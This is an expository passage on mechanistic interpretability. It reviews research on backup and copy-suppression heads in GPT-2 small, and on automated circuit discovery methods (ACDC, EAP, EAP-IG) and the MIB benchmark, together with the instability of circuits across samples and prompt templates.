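To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The gap between the names fell by only 5%. Other late heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the right name to the output. The researchers classed the eight strongest heads outside the known classes as backup name movers. Four behaved much like the originals, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to "John". Head 10.7, a negative name mover, even began to favour the right answer.

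This complicates circuit analysis in general. Someone who judged the name movers by the damage from removing them would conclude that they hardly matter, although they normally produce most of the answer. The effect also occurs outside sentences about Mary and John. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B, an open language model, on a million tokens of its training text, and also found it in models of other sizes and families. The repair was usually partial, and many of the heads it affected were in later layers.

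Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so rewards spare capacity. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that nothing switches on at all. Instead of deleting an important unit, they turned its signal down gradually and measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer. They found an approximately straight line:

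E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. The later unit contributes −0.5 in the intact model, against the right answer, and +0.5 when the signal is gone. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, but a researcher who only compared the intact model with the damaged one would think it had started to compensate for the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight.

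The main experiment asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the units' contributions at two others fairly well. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that much of what looks like backup is already present in the intact model, but three of the ten heads don't fit, and the line holds only within the normal range of the signal. If the account is right, a complete circuit for the task has to include the opposing heads and the strength of their opposition, even on prompts where they appear to do nothing useful.

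### One head on all text

The explanation of head 10.7, a negative name mover, extends far beyond the indirect-object task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training text. Generally, if earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends back to that token and lowers its score. For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 suppresses "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

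Part of the evidence comes from the weights and so doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. McDougall and colleagues computed what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They also computed which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token, and for 96% of the vocabulary it was that same token.

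To measure how much of the head this explains, they stripped it down to the proposed mechanism. The stripped head could use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each it could only lower the score of that token. They then compared the model's predictions in three conditions: with the head intact, with the stripped head, and with the head's direct effect on the output replaced by its average. The comparison used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 if they are identical:

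effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped head) / (divergence with the head's effect averaged out)

If replacing the head's output with its average changes the model's predictions by 0.100, and reducing the head to the proposed mechanism changes them by 0.023, the mechanism explains 77% of the head's effect. The measured figure on OpenWebText was 76.9%.

This number depends on how the head's effect is measured. The mechanism explained 82% of the head's effect on the model's average prediction error, but only 45% when McDougall and colleagues counted the size of the change on each token, whether helpful or harmful. The same stripping preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, so a score of 50% would have meant little. The stripped head also still used the original attention strengths. When the researchers recalculated attention from the predicted tokens alone,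 they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token. They acknowledge that they cannot say precisely when or how strongly the head acts.

Even so, the study corrects the earlier account. The "negative name mover" behaviour is copy suppression in sentences where the token to be copied is a name. On repeated strings of random tokens, the same head suppressed the continuation of the pattern more strongly than any other head in the model. The 15 templates could not have shown that these were one behaviour.

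Copy suppression also accounts for some of the repair after the name movers are removed. Head 10.7 and the other negative head no longer have a prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so they stop pushing it down. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to these two heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so they copy it more once the name movers are removed.

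Wang and colleagues connected 26 of the model's 144 heads into a circuit, but only for one kind of sentence, while McDougall and colleagues covered ordinary text, but only for one head, and mainly for what it writes directly to the output. Repeating McDougall and colleagues' work on the other 143 heads would still not explain the model. Their account of head 10.7 starts with a prediction made by earlier layers and does not explain where that prediction comes from, which presumably depends largely on the MLP blocks.

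### A complete formula that is too long to read

For the one-layer, attention-only transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied, a single formula covers every head and every input. It reduces each head to two tables, one for where the head attends and one for what it then predicts, and researchers can look up individual facts in them. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one head raises the score of "nes" as the next token, because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset.

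The tables are too large to read by hand. At one entry per second, reading all 24 tables of a model with 12 heads would take about 1,900 years. The entries also can't be interpreted separately, because a head may have a zero for some combination of tokens only because another head already handles it.

Elhage and colleagues therefore tried to summarise the tables by measuring which heads copy, meaning that attending to a token raises the score of that token or of similar ones. They used the eigenvalues of each head's output table, where a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted group of tokens that raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads. But a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens that the head attends to. The summary "this head copies" is easier to remember than the full table, which is too long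 to read, but it has exceptions. Describing head 10.7 in a larger model as a copy suppressor also sacrifices some accuracy for brevity, though the size of the exceptions has been at least roughly measured in that case.

### Viewing heads over many inputs

McDougall and colleagues needed a long investigation to understand one head. HeadVis, a tool that Anthropic released in May 2026, makes the first steps of such work much faster. It shows where a head attends across many passages of ordinary text, groups the head's activations to reveal possible separate behaviours, and lists the learned features that led the head to attend from one token to another. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used the tool on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with very uneven success.

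The easiest case was an induction head that matches words by sound. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound, and then predicts another line break.

Another head was already known from a study of how the model keeps track of line width. On ordinary text, it showed three unrelated behaviours: it attends from one line break to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the first. The examples and the features both suggested that the year behaviour covers 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

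An attention head known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions does more than its first study suggested. It seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to mention, including the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behaviour, but they have not described it precisely enough to test the description on new text.

The last head seems to attend to the odd one out. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to a country, but one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The head's weights are consistent with this, because they make a country a poor match for its own cities, even though the model represents them as similar. The pattern is much harder to see on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends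 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The head therefore seems to follow the rule outside the test sentences, but some of its examples on ordinary text have nothing to do with places, and it is hard to tell whether many others fit.

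A 98% success rate on purpose-built sentences therefore does not guarantee a good understanding of the head. The first three of Wang and colleagues' classes might well look just as different on ordinary text, because their names also come from a single task.

Examples are now fairly easy to get. By June 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, had made the displays available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Researchers still lack a good unit for analysing attention. Transcoders can split an MLP block into features that mostly have one meaning each, but no comparable method exists for attention. A head may combine several behaviours, and one behaviour may be spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues also looked at one pair of tokens at a time, which hides any rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". They would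 like a description of a single complex head that holds for all text. Their candidate is the answer-selection head, but they write that they are "nowhere near a complete description of it".

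## Automated circuit search and the averaging it relies on

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by deciding, one experiment at a time, which connection to patch next. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections, or edges, and larger models have many more, so researchers have increasingly left this choice to algorithms since 2023.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that earlier studies shared. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that shows it and a measure of how well the model does. They decide what counts as a part, such as an attention head or a single neuron. Then they patch repeatedly until they have discarded everything they can. Conmy and colleagues automated only this last step, with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

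### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC needs a set of prompts, each with a corrupted partner. It begins with the whole model and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it does the following:

1. Replace the activation that the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges discarded earlier stay corrupted.
2. Run the model on every prompt, compute the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the intact model, and average over the prompts.
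3. If removing the edge raised this average by less than a threshold τ, discard the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

One test was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit.

The search is greedy, so each decision affects the later ones, and in one experiment the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the result. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, the heads that push against the right answer. It did not find them when Conmy and colleagues measured the gap between the two names, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.

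### Estimating every edge at once

Testing each edge once on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs of GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as an activation changes. It then multiplies the gradient by the distance the activation would move if someone patched it. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair give an estimate for every edge in the model:

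score(e) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (z′<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>i</sub>) · ∇L(s<sub>i</sub>)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is what edge e carries on prompt s<sub>i</sub>, z′<sub>i</sub> is what it carries on the corrupted partner s′<sub>i</sub>, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the component that reads the edge. The average over prompts comes from the sum over i. Researchers usually rank the edges by the absolute value of the result.

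The estimates are rough. On a Python documentation completion task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks Syed and colleagues tried.

EAP fails badly where the loss is flat around the clean activation. For example, suppose an edge carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The model's score for the right answer stays at 4 while the activation is above 0.5, then falls steadily to 0 as the activation drops to 0. Patching the edge lowers the score by 4 points, but the slope at 1 is zero, so EAP's estimated effect is 0.

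Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at m points on the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one and averages the results:

score(e) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (z′<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>i</sub>) · (1/m) Σ<sub>k=1…m</sub> ∇L(s′<sub>i</sub> + (k/m)(s<sub>i</sub> − s′<sub>i</sub>))

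They use m = 5. If the activation in the example moves in step with the input, the five slopes are 8, 8, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 3.2, which is much closer to the true effect of 4.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG found. On the indirect-object task, however, both methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching soon passed 0.8. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports a similar error in the indirect-object circuit, where one head ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. A correction that also uses the curvature of the loss returns the head to the top 20.

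### The MIB benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested each new method on their own choice of tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four tasks: the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

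MIB uses two summary scores. If f(C<sub>k</sub>) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, then:

CPR = ∫ f(C<sub>k</sub>) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C<sub>k</sub>)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outdo the model because they leave out parts that work against the right answer. CMD measures the distance from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. It is the more relevant score for explaining the model. The table shows some CMD results:

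| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average over all models and tasks, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends it as the default. But every method did much worse on the science questions, the most realistic task, than on arithmetic, and on those questions plain EAP did slightly better than its successor, EAP-IG.

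The low scores are less impressive than they look because CMD gives every size range equal weight. A method would still score about 0.03 if its circuits failed completely at every tested size up to 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards. But Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, since larger ones are harder to interpret.

Exact patching did not always perform best. MIB includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so it can be used to check how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. EAP-IG with interpolated activations did so 81% of the time and exact patching only 28%, which was worse than random. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also point out that exact patching tests each edge alone, and removing many edges together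 may have quite a different effect.

A public competition on the benchmark brought modest gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. The best CMD on that task was 0.02, which exact patching had already reached. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, one team (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) replaced the greedy choice of edges with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals rose considerably but faithfulness hardly improved, which suggests that the scores themselves are the main weakness.

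The newest method tries to fix the problem with testing parts alone. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) again uses the name movers and their backups as its example. When the researchers patched each group by itself, the backups looked more important than the name movers, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14. When they also held samples of later heads at their original values, so that those heads could not compensate, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

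Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together and gradually learns which heads belong to the most damaging sets. They ran it on five tasks in three models and also measured how much removing the circuit reduces the behaviour and how much it harms performance on other tasks. JuntaLearner beat EAP-IG on both measures. On MIB's public test data, its circuits had a better CMD than those released with MAttr, another recent method. But JuntaLearner, too, looks for the heads with the largest average effect across a task's prompts.

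### An average can hide a mechanism

Suppose a model chooses between two names and has three edges that matter. P always favours the name that came first. Q favours the name that occurs only once, which is the right answer. R gives the right answer a little help. In half the prompts the right name comes first, and in the other half it comes second. The table gives each edge's effect on the gap between the right and the wrong name, on the assumption that effects simply add up:

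| | Right name comes first | Right name comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge P | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Edge Q | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Edge R | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Whole model | 8.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Circuit with Q and R | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A search for the two most important edges returns Q and R. P scores zero, although its effect on every prompt is 15 times that of R. The faithfulness test doesn't reveal the mistake, because the circuit's average gap equals the model's, which gives the circuit a perfect score of 1. Yet the circuit is wrong by 3 points on every prompt, and it omits the model's bias towards the first name.

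Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe the usual practice as averaging the scores over prompts and only then taking absolute values. If researchers took absolute values first, P would score 3 and enter the circuit. ACDC with KL divergence would also detect P, because the divergence is never negative and so opposite changes can't cancel. But neither method would reveal that P has opposite effects on two kinds of prompt, and both could still miss a mechanism that matters on only a few prompts. If removing an edge raises the divergence by 2 on one prompt in a hundred and by nothing on the others, the average rises by only 0.02, and ACDC discards the edge at any threshold above that.

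In real models, the sign of an edge's score can change with the data sample. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten resampled versions of the data and found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task had a positive score in some versions and a negative score in others. For the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on the colour questions, the figure was 6.5%. These edges might be noise, so the team tried filtering out edges with unreliable signs. On validation data for the indirect-object task, CMD improved from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma-2, but it worsened from 0.041 to 0.097 in GPT-2 small and from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen-2.5. At least the last two models probably rely on some of the discarded edges.

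### Changing how parts are removed

Faithfulness scores depend on how parts are removed, partly because the choice of replacement changes the task the circuit has to perform, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* pointed out in 2024. For example, if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name, and the parts outside it can do everything else needed to produce a name.

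The effect can be large. The MIB benchmark tests circuits by giving the removed edges their values from a corrupted prompt. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits that EAP found with the same kind of replacement had a CMD of 0.03, while those it found by replacing activations with their averages had a CMD of 0.29. Conmy and colleagues had seen a similar effect with ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm. ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it used zeros instead.

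Like Wang and colleagues, many researchers specify a circuit by its edges but test whole components. If a search selects one edge leaving a head, a strict test keeps only that edge, while their more lenient test keeps every edge leaving the head. Makou and colleagues evaluated 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models both ways, and accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test. Much of the apparent success can therefore come from connections that the search did not select. Published scores are comparable only if the researchers removed the same things in the same way. A benchmark with fixed rules helps with this, but the rules may still be the wrong ones.

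### The worst prompts

Researchers can look for the prompts on which a circuit does worst instead of averaging over all of them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ranked pairs of clean and corrupted prompts by how far published circuits departed from the full model. One of the worst pairs for the Python documentation task contains a function with the arguments "header", "response" and "node". The documentation has already described the first two, so the full model predicts "node", with a score of 21.3. The circuit ranks "file" first (20.1) and "line" second, both of which are arguments of the function in the corrupted prompt, and "node" third (17.9). The parts of the model outside the circuit carried values from the corrupted prompt and changed the answer, which they should not do if the circuit is faithful.

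Some bad cases are milder than this. In one of the worst pairs for the greater-than task, which asks for a year after 1694, the circuit and the model both rank 95 first. But Makou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

Wu and colleagues argue that most extreme scores on single prompts are an artefact of the measure. Faithfulness is the change in the circuit's output divided by the change in the model's, so it can become very large when the model barely responds to the change of prompt. If the model's output shifts by 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.3, faithfulness is 3. If the shifts are 10 and 10.2, it is 1.02, though the circuit is off by 0.2 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that very poor scores tended to occur where the model's response was small. This is a good reason not to read much into the ratio on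 a single prompt, but it doesn't explain why the documentation circuit gives the wrong answer where the model clearly prefers the right one.

### Resampling the data

The edges in a circuit may also depend on which prompts were sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this with the bootstrap in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They then compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either.

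The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges each with this overlap would share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. On average, the circuits' answers also differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts. The overlap was higher, about 0.8, when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. This is surprising because paraphrasing seems like the larger change.

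Settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they averaged scores and replaced activations found greater-than circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086) but had nearly the same error, 19% and 20%. On the indirect-object task, two variants shared a single edge, but these circuits had fewer than ten edges each and disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation.

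Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the method. Méloux and colleagues also computed exact patching effects for GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean, so even a perfect estimator would give quite different scores on different prompts. EAP's scores varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

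Better estimates can reduce the variation that comes from the method. Wu and colleagues noticed that EAP-IG weights the gradient at every step equally, even if the activation hardly moves in that step. Their variant, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation moves. For each of three tasks, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. But CEAP's scores are still averages, which Wu and colleagues argue are misleading when a model uses different edges for different sentence templates.

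Makou and colleagues found that repeated ACDC runs produced circuits with different edges that were functionally interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a stable core, since the Jaccard index gives trivial and vital edges equal weight. This is reassuring if the goal is to find a small subnetwork that performs the task, but less so if the goal is to identify which parts the model uses. One run may include an edge that the next omits, and the faithfulness score does not show which run is right.

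### What automation leaves to people

EAP-IG can score every edge of a model with billions of parameters on thousands of prompts, which nobody could do by hand, and MIB lets researchers compare the results. This is progress on the last step of the routine that Conmy and colleagues described. For the first step, a person still has to decide which prompts form one task, and the algorithm uses that grouping even if the model handles the prompts in several ways.

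The algorithms also do not explain what the parts do. ACDC's 68 edges for the greater-than task made sense because Hanna and others had already worked out by hand that some components detect the starting year and later ones favour larger numbers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining the parts still largely requires people, and that existing benchmarks, including MIB, test only whether a method finds the right ones. It introduces a benchmark for explanations written by AI agents.

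Méloux and colleagues propose penalising edges whose effects vary a lot between prompts. That would make circuits more stable, but it would exclude P even more firmly in the example above. They also suggest reporting a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single one, which would at least show how much the result depends on the sample.

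## Transfer experiments: does a circuit hold when the prompt changes?

To test whether a model handles all prompts for a task the same way, researchers keep the task, change the prompt, and check whether the circuit still accounts for the model's behavior.

### Repeated names and name order

The three-step algorithm for the indirect-object task cannot choose between the names when both occur twice, but GPT-2 small usually still chooses correctly. To find out how, Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". In a second variant, "Mary" occurs three times, so a model that suppressed the most repeated name would wrongly answer "John".

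They ran 200 prompts of each kind through the full model and through the original circuit of 26 heads, then looked for new circuits that fitted the variants better. The table shows how strongly each one favours "Mary" over "John", as a difference in logits:

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
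| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The extra names made the task harder for the model but made little difference to the original circuit, which gave the right answer almost every time. The circuit therefore failed as an explanation of the model.

The test was at fault because it cut off the second "Mary" from the heads that detect repetition. The original prompts contained no second "Mary", so the original circuit has no path from it to those heads. The test replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, so the heads could detect only the repetition of "John", and later heads suppressed "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary".

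When Nainani and colleagues repeated path patching on the new prompts, the same 26 heads again had the largest effects. The original circuit, which had 110 edges, lacked only some connections from the extra occurrences of "Mary". They added 10 edges for the prompts that contain the name twice and 20 for those that contain it three times, and the resulting circuits recovered just under 80% of the model's preference. Starting the search from the old circuit made reuse more likely, but the patching covered every head and revealed no new name movers. The mismatch was a sign that the original circuit was incomplete, and the model had not switched to a different one.

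The new circuits don't fully explain what determines which of two repeated names the model suppresses. Name order seems to be a factor, since the model did better when "Mary" came first and one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

Name order also matters on ordinary prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt instead of one for the whole dataset. Their method starts from a head that attends from one token to another. It splits everything that earlier components wrote at those tokens into many small signals, then removes the most influential ones until the head stops attending. The removed signals are the causes of the attention. The method then does the same for the heads that wrote those signals, and so on back to the input. It needs only one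 run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

The circuits fell into groups, but the basis for the grouping differed between models. In GPT-2 small, circuits grouped by whether the correct name came before or after the other name. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording, such as "working at" a place or "commuting to" it. In Gemma-2 2B, the grouping was weaker.

The two families in GPT-2 small share many heads, including name mover 9.9, which copies the answer in both but finds it in different ways. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automatic system labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the name with that mark. When the right name comes first, it can't carry this mark, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. Two circuit diagrams could therefore show the same head in the same role and still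 describe different procedures. Franco and colleagues similarly found that circuits for different languages reused components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

The labels are only rough guides. In a test on GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had labels that fitted their strongest examples better than random text. Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit found on one family of prompts works on another.

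### Low overlap between circuits

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in subject-verb agreement, where the model has to follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. They took 1,000 prompts from several templates, found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and measured how many edges each pair of circuits shared. The templates formed two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none across groups. Circuits also grouped by template in Pythia-160M, and on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks.

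Wu and colleagues conclude from this that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because a task can be phrased in countless ways and each template may have its own circuit. Interventions would then be unreliable too, since someone who adjusts a circuit on known templates can't be sure of the effect on a new one. They consider this dependence on the template a weakness of the models themselves, because a person can solve all the prompts with one procedure.

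They also tested whether a different kind of training would help, using models that other researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But so did circuits for different tasks, and by a similar amount on one of the two tasks tested. Each part of the sparser models may simply have been used for more tasks.

Makou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they varied word frequency instead. In their main task, each prompt contains five words followed by a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should then predict the target word. An induction head can do this with any words. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. Three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave them 75 circuits.

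The circuits differed a good deal. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, so two circuits of 100 edges would share about 54. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also consistently bigger. From the edges alone, one might have concluded that the model has separate circuits for rare and common words.

But circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, or about 56 shared edges in 100. Word frequency affected which edges the search selected, since the difference was statistically reliable in all five models, but most of the variation was unrelated to frequency.

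### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered by running each circuit on prompts from the other bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. In Pythia-410m, the figures were 96% and 95%.

They also looked for a core of edges shared across the five conditions. The edges selected in all five were not enough by themselves, reaching only 12% accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. Adding the edges selected in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between this strict core and the full circuits in the four models with more than 70 million parameters.

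The averages hide weaker transfer from common to rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues plausibly attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Even so, the common-word circuits for copying evidently lack some edges that help with rare words.

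Another of their measures asks whether one band's edges help the other bands:

transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other bands) / (gain on the same band)

The gain is the improvement from adding the edges to the strict core. A value of 1 means that the edges help every band equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own band. The copying circuits scored between 0.81 and 0.97. However, the added edges probably included some that other bands share, in which case the measure mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer. Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as selected for one band only, and say that such edges close almost none of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Yet in all five models the gain equals that entire gap.

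All these figures come from strict scoring, which keeps only the selected edges. Lenient scoring, which keeps every edge leaving a selected head, could have hidden failures of transfer. Suppose one circuit contains only the edge from head A to head B, and another only the edge from head A to head C. Lenient scoring makes the two circuits identical, so each works wherever the other does. The two methods differ most on the strict core of Pythia-1.4b, whose accuracy rises by 85 percentage points, from 12% to about 97%, under lenient scoring. Studies that score leniently can show that the same heads matter on new prompts, but not that the same connections do.

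A method that never finds separate mechanisms would also produce these results. Makou and colleagues therefore tested the method on their six small transformers that have separate components for copying from the prompt and for recalling a memorised mapping. In these models, copying depended on the attention heads in the last three of the four layers, and recall depended on the MLP blocks in the same three layers.

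The method detected the two mechanisms every time. Circuits found for the same rule on different samples had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of −0.06, so adding the edges for one rule slightly harmed performance on the other.

This was an easy case, because the two rules used different kinds of component. It doesn't show that the method would detect two procedures that use the same heads, like those Franco and colleagues describe. The search also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so the test could miss a difference between two bands that use the same edge at different positions. Makou and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

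They also make an argument that doesn't rely on circuits. They copied the full model's internal state at the last token from one prompt to another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. But the copying worked best in late layers (in Pythia-410m, the last or second-to-last of 24). The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it did so.

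### What would settle the disagreement

The two sets of results are compatible. Wu and colleagues changed the sentence frame, while Makou and colleagues kept the frame and changed the words in it, even when they studied agreement. A model could easily treat rare and common nouns alike and still process two sentence structures differently. The disagreement is about what low overlap implies.

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't by itself show that the model uses different mechanisms. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, one search may keep the first head and another may keep the second. For example, the copying circuits from the same band performed equally well even though they shared little more than half their edges.

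Wu and colleagues found much lower overlap than that between groups of templates. It is even lower than the 0.21 between the two rules in the small transformers, although overlaps from different models and circuit sizes are not strictly comparable. This is a good reason to suspect separate mechanisms, but it remains a suspicion until someone tests whether the circuits transfer. Wu and colleagues mention one relevant case in a footnote, in which a circuit that should have made the model favour plural verbs made it favour singular verbs when patched into a different prompt.

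A decisive experiment would run the circuits from each group of templates on the other group's prompts, with strict scoring, and on fresh prompts from their own templates as a baseline. If a circuit did equally well on both sets of prompts, the low overlap would only show that the search had picked different edges with the same function. If it worked on its own template but failed on the other group's prompts, the model would have to be using something on those prompts that the circuit lacks.

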